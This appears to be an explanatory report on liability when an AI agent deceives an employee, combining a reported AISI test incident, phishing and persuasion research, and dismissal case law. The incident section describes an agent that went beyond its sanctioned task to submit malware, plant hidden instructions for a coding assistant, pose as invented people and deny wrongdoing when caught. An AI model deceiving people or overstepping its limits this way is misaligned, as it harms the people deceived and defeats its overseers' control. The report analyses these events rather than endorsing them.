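# Who is to blame when an AI system socially engineers an employee

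## What it means for an AI system to socially engineer an employee

Social engineering is getting a person to do something harmful by deceiving or pressuring them, instead of breaking a technical barrier. Examples include a caller who poses as the IT department to get a password, and a fraudster who writes to the accounts team as the chief executive and asks them to pay an invoice before lunch. Until recently, a human chose the lie each time. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can take actions such as sending messages or changing files, can now choose the lie themselves. In July 2026, one of them tried to deceive real people although nobody had told it to.

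When such an attempt works, an employee approves a payment, releases code or hands over a password, and somebody loses money. Other parties also had a part in it, though the employee is the easiest to blame because their name is on the approval. The employer set the rules the employee worked under, the developer trained the AI model, and the deployer ran the AI system. The deployer may also be the developer or the employer. The person harmed is whoever bears the loss, which can be the employer or an outsider such as a customer.

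In a hypothetical case, a release engineer at a software company decides which code changes go into the version that customers run. One AI agent runs four accounts that appear to belong to different people. The first, presented as an outside contributor, proposes a small fix that contains malicious code. The second reports having tested the fix, the third complains of the crash it is meant to cure, and the fourth presses for a release that day because its users are stuck. The engineer reads the messages, looks over the change and approves it, and the company's customers lose $1 million.

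### Who runs the AI system

Those facts leave out who ran the agent, and a good deal of the blame turns on that.

If a criminal used the AI system as a tool, then a human intended the deception, and the system played roughly the same role as a forged letter. The criminal's legal position is fairly clear. But victims often cannot find the criminal, or find that the money is gone, so they turn to the engineer and the employer.

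Suppose instead that another organisation ran the agent for a lawful purpose, and the agent went beyond what the organisation wanted. No human intended the lie, but this case has an identifiable deployer, which chose the task, gave the agent internet access and decided how closely to watch it.

When an employee is deceived by the employer's own AI assistant, the employer is also the deployer. For example, a company might give its engineers an assistant to speed up releases, and the assistant, to finish its task, writes that the security team has cleared a change the team has never seen. The company supplied the tool and probably encouraged the engineer to rely on it, which makes it harder for the company to complain that the engineer did so.

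The remaining case is an internal model, meaning one used inside the AI laboratory that built it, often before any public release. The developer, deployer and employer are then the same company, and outsiders may never hear of the event. Internal models have already acted outside their assigned tasks. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, OpenAI attributes a 2026 security incident mainly to an internal model, though that incident involved no deception of people.

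A real event can fit more than one of these cases. A criminal, or someone else's agent, can hide instructions in a document that the employer's assistant will read, which is called prompt injection. An outsider is then steering an assistant that the employer runs.

### Manipulation and plain error

An AI system can also mislead an employee by mistake. If an assistant misreads a log and reports that all tests passed, its answer is false, but it did not produce that answer to influence the engineer. A system manipulates someone when it produces messages for their effect on the person's decision, and would do so whether or not the messages were true. Invented identities, false urgency and the removal of evidence after a challenge are strong signs of manipulation. An observer can look for these signs without first deciding whether software has intentions.

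The distinction between error and manipulation affects how far the employee is at fault. After a plain error, the natural questions are how reliable the tool usually was and whether the employee should have checked its output. Manipulation can defeat the check itself, as it did in the example, where the release engineer had corroboration for the fix from three seemingly unrelated accounts, but all of it came from the agent that wrote the malicious code. Some cases could reasonably count as either error or manipulation, such as when an assistant overstates its confidence so that the user stops asking questions.

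### The AISI incident of July 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs, 43 of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

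Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, accounted for 17 of the actions, and one GPT-5.6 Sol run accounted for the other two. The one-in-five rate is less informative than it looks because the actions were not independent. AISI traces most of them to one sustained line of activity by one agent, and some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

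In the most serious run, the agent was searching GitHub, where programmers share and review code, for anything connected with its task. It found a network-scanning program called myNetwork, whose developer's email domain also appeared in the records of the agent's test machine. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent wrongly concluded from this that infecting the project would give it control of a target on the range. It opened a GitHub account and submitted malware hidden in a pull request, which is a proposed code change that the project's maintainer can accept or refuse. It also posted a bug report on another of the developer's projects, with concealed instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), shows that the agent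 also emailed two maintainers under invented names and wrote a fake notice, meant for the next AI agent to read, that the change already had approval.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas whom Reuters (2026) later identified, posted a public warning that the change contained malware. He had come across the project while looking for work to put on his résumé. The agent's account denied the claim. The agent then altered the code to remove the evidence and said the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing. Through a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, the agent reported that the change was clean and pressed the maintainer to accept it. A summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison also reproduces, includes a plan to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that it would look like independent feedback.

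Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

In its short summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but the full story is more useful for judging a deceived employee. By the time the maintainer refused, a stranger had publicly warned about the code, and the stranger, though right, had begun to have doubts. Nobody can say what the maintainer would have done without that warning. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. Still, this is a single episode, and experiments are a better guide to how often people give in.

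AISI names several causes. The agent kept looking for a way through a hard task, and deception emerged as a by-product. In some runs, AISI had mistakenly paired the new range with the old range's prompt, which made the task look impossible by the intended route. This cannot fully explain the behaviour, since the agent did the same in some runs with the right instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and had not thought this clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. AISI also had no monitoring built to watch the runs live. On 28 July, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

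Commentators disagree about whether the agent exceeded its instructions. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules but had not broken them. A reader commenting on his post quoted a line of the prompt that urged the agent to try other methods if its first approach failed. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that the system hacked as people had asked it to, and that talk of "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made this possible. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, says that agents built on several companies' models have repeatedly used methods their operators had not authorised, which suggests to him a stubborn problem rather than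 a quirk of one company's training.

The difference matters considerably for liability. Schneier's reading points to the deployer, who wrote the task and opened the internet connection, while Hobbhahn's points to the developer, who trained the agent. Both may be right about the same event. But the lack of a written prohibition doesn't seem enough to show that nothing went wrong in the agent's design. A human contractor who was told to try everything and then forged references could hardly defend this by saying the brief didn't mention forgery. AISI was counting on training to instill similar restraint in the agent, but the training failed to do so. "Exceeding its instructions" is therefore best taken to mean going beyond what the deployer intended, whether or not the deployer expressly prohibited it.

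The incident is limited as evidence because AISI observed only a few events, under conditions that ordinary users do not have, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, Anthropic made a similar point, noting the open internet access and disabled safeguards, but did not confirm the technical details. It later said it planned its own assessment of the transcripts. A further test suggests that the problem is not confined to Mythos 5. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

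It is also unclear whether the agent was treating its targets as real. SC Media reports that its reasoning sometimes pointed to the real world and sometimes to a test environment. This matters a good deal for any claim that depends on knowledge, such as fraud, but less for whether the messages were manipulative, since the false reviewer and the timed comment were there to mislead whoever read them.

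AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. The maintainers had no connection with the test, so the agent was not targeting an employee of the organisation that ran it. The release-engineer example extends the incident by analogy to a case in which an employee gives in and customers lose money.

### Negligence and vicarious liability

Most arguments over who pays for such a loss run through one of two legal ideas. Negligence is failure to take reasonable care where care is owed, causing harm the law compensates. The person suing has to establish four things:

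- Duty: the defendant had to take care to protect this sort of claimant from this sort of harm. A software company may well owe such a duty to customers who install its updates, though its contracts may limit what it has to pay, and English and American courts are slower to find a duty where the loss is purely financial.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below that of a reasonable person in the same position. The right comparison for the release engineer is a competent release engineer with the same four messages on the screen, not somebody who knows how the story ended.
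- Causation: the loss would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is not too remote. An engineer who skipped a scan that would have missed the malware anyway did not cause the loss by skipping it.
- Damage: the claimant suffered actual harm, here the $1 million. If AISI is right that its incident harmed nobody, a negligence claim over it would fail at this point, however careless the set-up.

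A court can ask these questions of the engineer, the employer, the deployer and the developer separately, and more than one of them may have been negligent.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong its employee committed in the course of work, whether or not the employer was at fault. A delivery company pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist, even if it trained the driver well and maintained the van. The employee must have committed a wrong, so the company is liable to the customers if the release engineer was negligent. If the engineer took reasonable care and the agent's deception succeeded anyway, the company is not vicariously liable, and the customers have to show that the company itself was careless, perhaps because it let one person release code on the word of strangers. Customers seeking compensation from the company may therefore have an awkward incentive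 to prove that the deceived employee was at fault.

English and American law do not treat an AI system as a legal person or an employee, so ordinary vicarious liability does not cover the system's own conduct. It is an open question whether courts should extend the doctrine by analogy, making deployers liable for what their AI systems do as employers are for what their employees do.

It is also unsettled how a court would treat an employee manipulated by an AI system that no human had told to deceive. No lawsuit or ruling appears in the published accounts of the AISI incident. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police and whether any affected party was considering legal action, but received no immediate reply. This is weak evidence about courts in general, because it concerns one incident with no known loss to sue over, and a ruling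 may exist elsewhere. Most decided cases on deceived employees involve human deceivers, so applying them to an AI agent that acted unprompted means arguing by analogy.

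## How well people resist AI-written deception

The closest evidence of how a reasonable person would have responded to the messages that deceived an employee comes from experiments in which researchers try to deceive or persuade many people and count how many give in. The resulting rate can't establish whether a particular employee was careless, because a common mistake can still be careless. But if a third of a workforce falls for the same message, it is hard to argue that only an unusually careless employee would. It is unclear how much weight a court would give such figures.

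### Written messages

Most measurements concern phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a link, reveal a password or run a file. Spear phishing, which is tailored to one recipient, used to take a lot of work because somebody had to research each target.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on 7,741 employees of a German university. For 3,310 staff with some public information online, language models summarised web search results about each person and wrote them a personalised email, for about three cents each. Of these staff, 10.0% clicked the link. Two other groups of about 2,170 people each received generic emails, and 3.7% clicked when an AI system had written the email, compared with 4.1% when a human had. A researcher with experience in phishing also wrote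 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2% of those recipients clicked.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That is probably too strong, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information about them, who may differ in other ways. When the researchers sent generic emails to small samples of staff who had public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. The trial probably understates the danger in other respects, because the staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming and the models were small ones running on local hardware. The result for human-written emails suggests that better models could get more clicks, although it is based on only 24 clicks.

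An experiment from 2024 had produced much higher rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for a control email. The 101 participants were split into four groups, so a few people acting differently would have changed any of these rates noticeably. The two studies differ on whether AI matches a skilled human, perhaps because Heiding and colleagues used the most capable models of the time.

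*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test on 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation worked as well as emails written by communications professionals.

### Whole conversations

Unlike a single email, an agent can answer objections, as the agent in the AISI incident did when a student challenged its code. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion over whole conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a human for about 15 minutes. The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than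 professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers held an AI system to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, up from 12 with them. Participants were also poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt the partner had lied (r = 0.05). This weakens the argument that an employee should have noticed a falsehood just by reading carefully, at least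 when it appeared among dozens of plausible details.

These participants were volunteers with little at stake, and nobody asked them to break a workplace rule. The effect on their opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again, typically ten months later. That matters for politics, but it doesn't protect an employee who approves a payment the same afternoon.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an actual fraud in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Their 22 participants texted for a week with one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Roughly ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The comparison is rough because the two partners recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours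 of training rather than experienced fraudsters.

### Cloned voices and faces

An employee who doubts an email may try to speak to the sender, but a familiar voice is now weak confirmation. In *VIPBench* (2026), 1,290 listeners compared pairs of recordings and mistook an AI clone for the person it copied in roughly six out of ten judgments. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a study by Barrington and colleagues in which participants matched the clone to the real speaker about 80% of the time. The same participants could tell whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another large experiment, with English and Mandarin recordings, listeners spotted 73% of the fakes.

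People did worst on recordings of scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants correctly labelled an average of 6 clips out of 16, or 37.5%. Those who had received phishing education averaged 6.4, so the education gave them no reliable advantage.

All these listeners knew they were judging voices. An employee taking a call from the finance director is not told to do this and would plausibly do worse. But the employee can hang up and ring a number already on file, which no listener in an experiment could do. It therefore seems unreasonable to blame employees for failing to hear that a voice was synthetic, and more reasonable to ask whether they skipped a call-back that the situation plainly required.

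The evidence on video is more limited. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed people who had worked inside romance-scam operations. Of the 34 they asked about AI, at least three quarters said synthetic faces or voices were part of the work, including short video calls with a swapped face to "verify" an invented identity. This suggests that criminals find the technique useful, but it doesn't show how often a careful viewer would see through it.

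### From a click to a loss

Much of the research relies on click rates, which are easy to collect, but a click seldom does harm by itself. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* points out that a click alone often fails to compromise a computer, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. The recipient usually has to go further, for example by typing a password into a fake page, and the attacker must then get past any other protections the employer has.

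The share of people who go further than clicking varies a great deal. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on eight simulated phishing emails sent to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails and took a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling a malicious file, on 4.14%, or nearly three quarters of those they clicked. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns at an American university with 19,341 employees and found a wider gap. The click rate was 12.47%, but in the campaigns that asked for a password, only 2.99% of recipients gave one.

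A click rate can also make people look more resistant than they are, because it includes people who never saw the message. In the campaigns where the university tracked opening, recipients opened only 35% of the emails, so the click rate among people who read them must be higher.

Someone who clicks a link can still stop at the page it opens, but the release engineer has no such chance because approving the code is itself the harmful act. People probably also take more care over an approval than over a link, so these percentages don't apply directly to the engineer's decision.

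### What training changes

Employers often respond to phishing with training, and may later cite that training when they blame someone. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested such training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider, during eight months of simulated phishing. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, only an error message. The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. How recently an employee had taken the compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference.

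One likely reason is that few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who didn't, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Lain and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, had earlier found that training made employees slightly worse at resisting phishing. Employees sent to a training page after a mistake clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for a group of about the same size without training. They suggest that the page may have given people a false sense of security. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm.

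Warnings did much better. In the ETH Zurich trial, a short notice above the email, warning that it looked suspicious, cut clicks by about two thirds. But such a notice can only work if software has already found something odd about the message.

The evidence therefore gives only weak support to an employer who says "we trained you to spot this". The employer has a stronger case if the training set out a rule, such as never changing a supplier's bank details without a phone call, because employees can follow a rule without recognising the lie. These trials measured whether people fell for emails, so they provide little evidence about whether people follow such rules.

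### Many attempts

Suppose that an AI agent makes 100 attempts to deceive a company's staff and that each has a 2% chance of success. The chance that any one attempt fails is 0.98, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others, but real attempts are not. Hydari and colleagues found that employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for those who had not. An alert employee can also protect everyone else by reporting a message early, and Rozema and Davis found that reports came before clicks in 36–55% of campaigns. But an agent that learns from each refusal may improve its chances.

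The ETH Zurich data give a rough idea of the formula's error. For eight emails and a click rate of 5.67%, the formula, which assumes that clicks are independent, predicts that 37% of employees would click at least once, and 32% did. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees had clicked by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth.

The table applies some of the measured effects to the same 100 attempts, along with two invented examples of a second approver. It assumes independence throughout, so the figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

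| Safeguard | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 87% |
| Training, with the 9.5% relative reduction that Ho and colleagues estimated | 1.81% | 84% |
| Warnings that cut successes by two thirds, as in Lain and colleagues | 0.67% | 49% |
| A second approver who reads the same messages and misses half of what the first missed | 1% | 63% |
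| A second approver who checks separately and misses 2% | 0.04% | 4% |

Making each person slightly more careful barely changes the outcome, because the attacker needs only one success and another personalised email costs three cents. It helps more to design a process in which one person's mistake isn't enough for the attack to succeed. The second check must rely on something the attacker doesn't control, such as a call to a known number or a security scan of the code. A colleague who reads the same four accounts as the release engineer is likely to be misled too. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the German university trial, similarly advises organisations to assume that some accounts will be compromised and to contain the damage.

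If a company lets one approval release code to every customer, an attack will predictably succeed at some point, even if staff are careful. This is a reason to examine whether the employer took enough care, but it doesn't prove that the deceived employee was careful.

### Deceptions that most people catch

Some phishing emails are less convincing than others, and falling for one of those looks worse. At UC San Diego Health, only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Rozema and Davis graded their emails in advance on the Phish Scale, which the US standards agency NIST developed to measure how hard a phishing email is to spot. Click rates rose from 7.0% for emails that were easy to spot to 15.0% for hard ones. An employer could grade a real message the same way before deciding how much to blame the person who believed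 it.

The low click rates should be read with some care because the 98% who didn't click on the Outlook email include people who never opened it. The fair comparison for an employee who clicked is with colleagues who read the message and had a similar job to do.

AI-written messages can also be weak. Czybik and colleagues found that staff with the most public information about them were the least likely to click, at 6.3%, and suggest that the models, given more material, wrote vaguer emails that strayed from the facts. A warning can also come from somebody else, as it did in the AISI incident. A release engineer who saw such a warning beside the code and approved it without investigating would be much harder to defend than one who had seen only four accounts agreeing.

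## When an employer may discipline or dismiss the deceived employee

A manager will probably be the first to judge the release engineer, well before any customer's claim reaches a court. The manager can issue a warning, withdraw the engineer's authority to approve releases, or dismiss the engineer with or without notice. In four cases between 2018 and 2021, courts and tribunals reviewed the dismissal of an employee who had believed a fraudulent email from a human fraudster.

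An employee's protection depends heavily on the country. In nearly every American state, employment is "at will", so a company can dismiss an engineer for falling for a deception, or for no stated reason, unless a contract or union agreement prevents it or the motive is unlawful. England, Australia, the Netherlands and Malta, where the four cases arose, protect employees more, though their tests for dismissal differ.

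### Two claims in English law

An employer may dismiss an employee without notice (summary dismissal) only for a serious breach of the employment contract. An employee who thinks the breach was not that serious can claim for wrongful dismissal, a kind of breach of contract. The tribunal then decides for itself what the employee did and whether it was serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. An employee who wins usually gets the pay they would have earned during the notice period.

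Unfair dismissal is a separate, statutory claim that concerns whether the employer acted reasonably in dismissing the employee. In a misconduct case, the tribunal considers whether the employer genuinely believed that the employee had done wrong, and had reasonable grounds for this after a reasonable investigation. Dismissal must also fall within the "range of reasonable responses", meaning the penalties that a reasonable employer might choose. If one reasonable employer would have dismissed the engineer and another would have given a final warning, both penalties are within the range, and the tribunal must not overturn the dismissal just because it would have preferred the warning. The tribunal also considers whether the employer followed a fair procedure. Compensation can cover earnings lost after the notice period would have ended.

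An employee can win either claim and lose the other. If the company dismisses the engineer with full notice but no hearing, it has honoured the notice term, but the dismissal is probably unfair. If the company dismisses the engineer without notice because it reasonably but mistakenly believes the engineer saw a public warning about the code and ignored it, the dismissal may be fair because the belief was reasonable. But the company would still owe notice pay if the serious breach never happened.

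### The finance director who chose not to check

The English case concerns only notice. On the afternoon of 15 April 2019, John Hind, the finance director of an agricultural machinery company with about 78 staff, received an email that displayed the name of his managing director, Robert Willey. It asked what time the bank stopped taking payments that day. Hind noticed it came from a Virgin Media address he had never seen, but he knew Willey was at a funeral and assumed he was using his personal account.

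Hind replied with the cut-off time, and seven minutes later the sender asked him to pay £6,225 to a payee new to the company. He passed the request to his finance manager, who asked what it was for. Hind said he didn't know, and he authorised the payment. He then sent the confirmation to Willey's real work address instead of the one he had been writing to. Willey, who knew nothing about any payment, read it the next morning, and the fraud was discovered. The company dismissed Hind without notice two weeks after the payment.

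His contract gave him three months' notice. He had worked there for just under 18 months, and an employee then needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, so he could sue only for breach of contract. (Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, the two years are due to fall to six months in January 2027, which would let somebody in his position bring both claims.)

In the Employment Tribunals case *Hind v Househam Sprayers Limited*, decided in January 2020, Judge Clark rejected Hind's claim. The company had to prove that his conduct had undermined the trust and confidence in that particular contract so badly that it should no longer have to employ him. The conduct did not have to be dishonest. The company's barrister cited a High Court ruling that very considerable negligence can also damage the relationship beyond repair, and the judge treated that ruling as a useful illustration.

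The judge first considered Hind's role as finance director, who is not "a clerk or junior manager". Hind was responsible for authorising payments and maintaining the company's financial controls. The judge then considered the warning signs, which included the strange address, the unknown payee and the lack of any explanation. The finance manager had instinctively asked the obvious question, which was itself evidence that the request was unusual. Hind's department was busy, but the judge could not accept that workload explained what happened, since an unexplained demand for immediate payment is the sort of task a busy office would put off first.

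Hind normally checked whether a payment was due and whether it matched an invoice or purchase order, but he repeatedly told the tribunal that he did not do this when Willey was involved. The judge called this "a positive choice" and found that the scam would have failed without it. This choice mattered most, and Hind had made it before the fraudster wrote to him. Willey may have been hard to challenge, as Hind described him as a demanding boss. But the judge found no evidence of compulsion and did not treat Hind's practice of skipping the checks as an excuse.

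The judge thought Hind could have asked about the payment in his emails with the person he believed was Willey. This part of the reasoning is less convincing when the deceiver is an AI agent. Hind's questions would have gone to the fraudster, and an agent could have answered at once with a plausible reason and a matching invoice, which would have made Hind more confident. The checks he skipped are a better basis for blame because some of them relied on the company's own records, which the sender did not control.

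Hind also complained about the disciplinary procedure, the harshness of the penalty, and the company's treatment of another employee, who had caused a cyber-attack the year before and kept their job. Judge Clark said these points might have some force in a claim about fairness, but he was not deciding whether the dismissal was fair, so the ruling doesn't establish that it was. Later tribunals are also free not to follow the ruling, because it is a first-instance decision.

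### The branch manager and the hijacked account

An Australian tribunal did decide the fairness question, in a case where the fraud was much harder to detect. Kylie Smith managed a Bank of Queensland branch, and one of her customers, a builder, was waiting for the last A$37,500 of a construction loan. A fraudster had taken over the builder's email account. On 1 April 2020, a few hours after the builder sent a genuine invoice, the fraudster wrote from it in the same thread, asking Smith to hold the payment because "we are missing on some payments". A second message asked her to pay into an account at another bank.

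Smith asked for a corrected invoice and got one that was almost identical to the original. She wrote the new account details onto a payment form that the builder had signed in 2018 with the destination account left blank. The bank required one person to prepare the form and another to authorise it. Smith had prepared it, but she was also the only person in the branch who could authorise it, so she asked a colleague to sign as preparer and signed as authoriser herself. She did not phone the builder. The bank recovered only about A$7,500 and dismissed her in May with four weeks' pay in place of notice.

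Smith received notice pay, so the case was only about whether the dismissal was fair. Australia's workplace tribunal asks whether a dismissal was "harsh, unjust or unreasonable". It decides for itself whether the conduct was serious enough to justify dismissal, rather than deferring to a reasonable employer's view as an English tribunal would.

The bank argued, with good reason, that it expected its staff to follow procedure, not to be detectives, so the odd grammar of the emails didn't matter. It said that at least four times, Smith should have made a phone call lasting about a minute and didn't. She accepted that she would have had to verify a customer's identity before acting on an emailed request to move cash from a deposit to another bank. The bank saw no reason to treat a loan differently.

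In *Kylie Smith v Bank of Queensland Ltd* (2021), Deputy President Asbury of the Fair Work Commission agreed with much of this. She found four red flags: talk of missing payments, the alteration of a form the customer had already signed, the need to find somebody to sign as preparer, and repeated emails complaining that the money had not arrived, which Smith answered while on leave. Asbury concluded that Smith's carelessness came close to negligence but did not reach it, and that her failure to follow procedure was not wilful. "Negligence" here seems to mean something worse than it does in a claim for damages, because Asbury also found that Smith had not taken proper care.

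She nevertheless ruled the dismissal unfair, partly because of the bank's own failings. It had not trained Smith to deal with this type of fraud, or to do the lender's job she was doing because the branch had no lender that day. The branch was also short of staff in the first weeks of the pandemic. An audit in 2018 had missed the pre-signed form. Colleagues who received the later emails from Smith did not phone the builder either, although Smith had asked one of them to.

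The deception was also hard to detect. The bank's investigator had listed differences between the real and fraudulent emails, including routing data that nobody reading the message would see. Under questioning, the investigator conceded that the differences were apparent only in hindsight. The request also fitted what Smith knew about the builder, who resented the bank's control over his money.

Asbury wrote that Smith deserved strong censure and that "the balance is fine". The bank could have removed her authority to approve payments, supervised her more closely, moved her to another branch or retrained her. The bank's procedure was also flawed, because it had put the allegations to Smith but had not told her the real reason for dismissing her, which was that her manager had lost confidence in her ability to do the job. The Commission later ordered the bank to give Smith her job back and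 pay her A$54,482.28 in lost wages and pension contributions, according to iTnews' *Bank of Queensland told to reinstate manager that fell for BEC scam* (BEC is business email compromise).

An English tribunal might well have reached a different result. When someone deciding a case afresh finds it finely balanced, a reasonable employer could plausibly decide it the other way, and in England that would normally be enough for the employer. Smith's case would then depend more on the complaint about procedure.

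### Pathé and the Maltese tribunal

In March 2018, fraudsters posing as the head of Pathé, the French cinema group, wrote to Dertje Meijer, who ran its Dutch arm. DutchNews' *Internet con men ripped off Pathe NL for €19m in sophisticated fraud* reports, from the court documents, that they described a secret takeover in Dubai and asked for €826,521, saying the parent company would repay it that month. More requests followed. By 27 March the Dutch company had paid €19,244,304, some of it from the parent's own funds, and the next day headquarters in Paris began asking what the money was for.

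Meijer and her finance director, Edwin Slutter, both had doubts. She forwarded him one of the first emails and remarked that it was strange. Von Sychowski (2018), in *Details of Pathé Nederland's €19.2M Loss to "CEO-fraud" Revealed*, quotes Slutter's reaction to a later exchange: "Curious process. Never experienced anything like that." Meijer asked to discuss the matter by telephone, but the fraudsters replied that the accounting firm's standards did not allow it. As far as the published accounts show, neither Meijer nor Slutter called Paris on a number they already had.

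Pathé dismissed both, and Slutter went to court. Dutch law allows instant dismissal only for an "urgent reason", which the employer has to prove. As Law & More's *Summary dismissal in the Netherlands* explains, judges set a high threshold because the employee loses notice and salary immediately, and often unemployment benefit. The Amsterdam court found no evidence that anybody at Pathé had taken part in the fraud or known about it, and concluded that a professional gang had won the employees' trust. It rejected the instant dismissal but ruled that Slutter could not return. It ended his contract on 1 December, and Pathé had to pay his salary of about €13,500 a month until then.

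Press accounts differ on how the court viewed the warning signs. DutchNews reports that the court ruled for Slutter even though he had ignored several red flags. The Dutch trade publication Security Management reports in *ceo fraude kostte pathe 19 miljoen euro* that the judge thought Pathé had overstated that accusation. The first account implies that a sophisticated deception can excuse an executive who missed real warnings, while the second suggests that the warnings were weaker than Pathé claimed. Either way, the court treated the right to end his employment as separate from the right to end it without notice, much as English law does.

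In the Maltese case, the employer lost nothing. A financial controller at Arkadia Marketing received a spoof email that appeared to come from his general manager, asking for an urgent payment of €45,000. Colleagues prepared the payment, and he and another colleague approved it. Two days later, after a message saying that the money had not arrived, he phoned the general manager with an update and discovered the fraud. He told the bank, which cancelled the transfer, and reported the fraud to the police. He also offered to cover any loss from his salary. (A Scottish court considered whether an employer can insist on repayment in Peebles v Reilly.) The company dismissed him anyway, calling him grossly negligent.

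Ganado Advocates' *Employee Scam Victim Found To Be Unfairly Dismissed* (2021), a law firm's summary, reports that Malta's Industrial Tribunal found the controller's dismissal unfair. The company knew about sophisticated phishing but had not put adequate safeguards in place, and the controller had been working under pressure and acted quickly once he discovered the scam. The tribunal also held him partly at fault for not checking the email properly, so it awarded two-thirds of the compensation he had asked for. Reducing the award is useful because it lets a tribunal recognise mistakes on both sides, which is hard to do if it can only uphold or condemn the dismissal. English tribunals can similarly reduce compensation for unfair dismissal when the employee's conduct contributed to the dismissal.

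The controller said his colleagues had also seen the email. The company therefore had two approvers, as good practice suggests, but both relied on the same forged message.

### What counted for and against the employees

These four cases help show which facts tribunals take seriously. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because there are only four and each comes from a different legal system. They are also not a random sample, because most dismissed employees never get a ruling.

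The size of the loss seems to matter less than one might expect. Hind lost his claim after a loss of £6,225, while Slutter successfully challenged an instant dismissal after a loss of €19.2 million. Their claims were different, so this doesn't show that Dutch judges are more lenient. But Judge Clark said the company was concerned about how Hind had lost the money, and would have been even if somebody had stopped the payment at the last minute. By that reasoning, an employee can lose their job over a deception that did no harm, and a large loss is weak evidence of serious misconduct.

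A more senior employee has to meet a higher standard, but job title is only a rough guide. An employee's excuse is weaker the closer the mistake is to the work they were hired to do. Asbury held Smith's position as branch manager against her over missing payments at her own branch, but made more allowance for the loan paperwork, which was someone else's field. Judge Clark was stricter with Hind because checking payments was central to his job.

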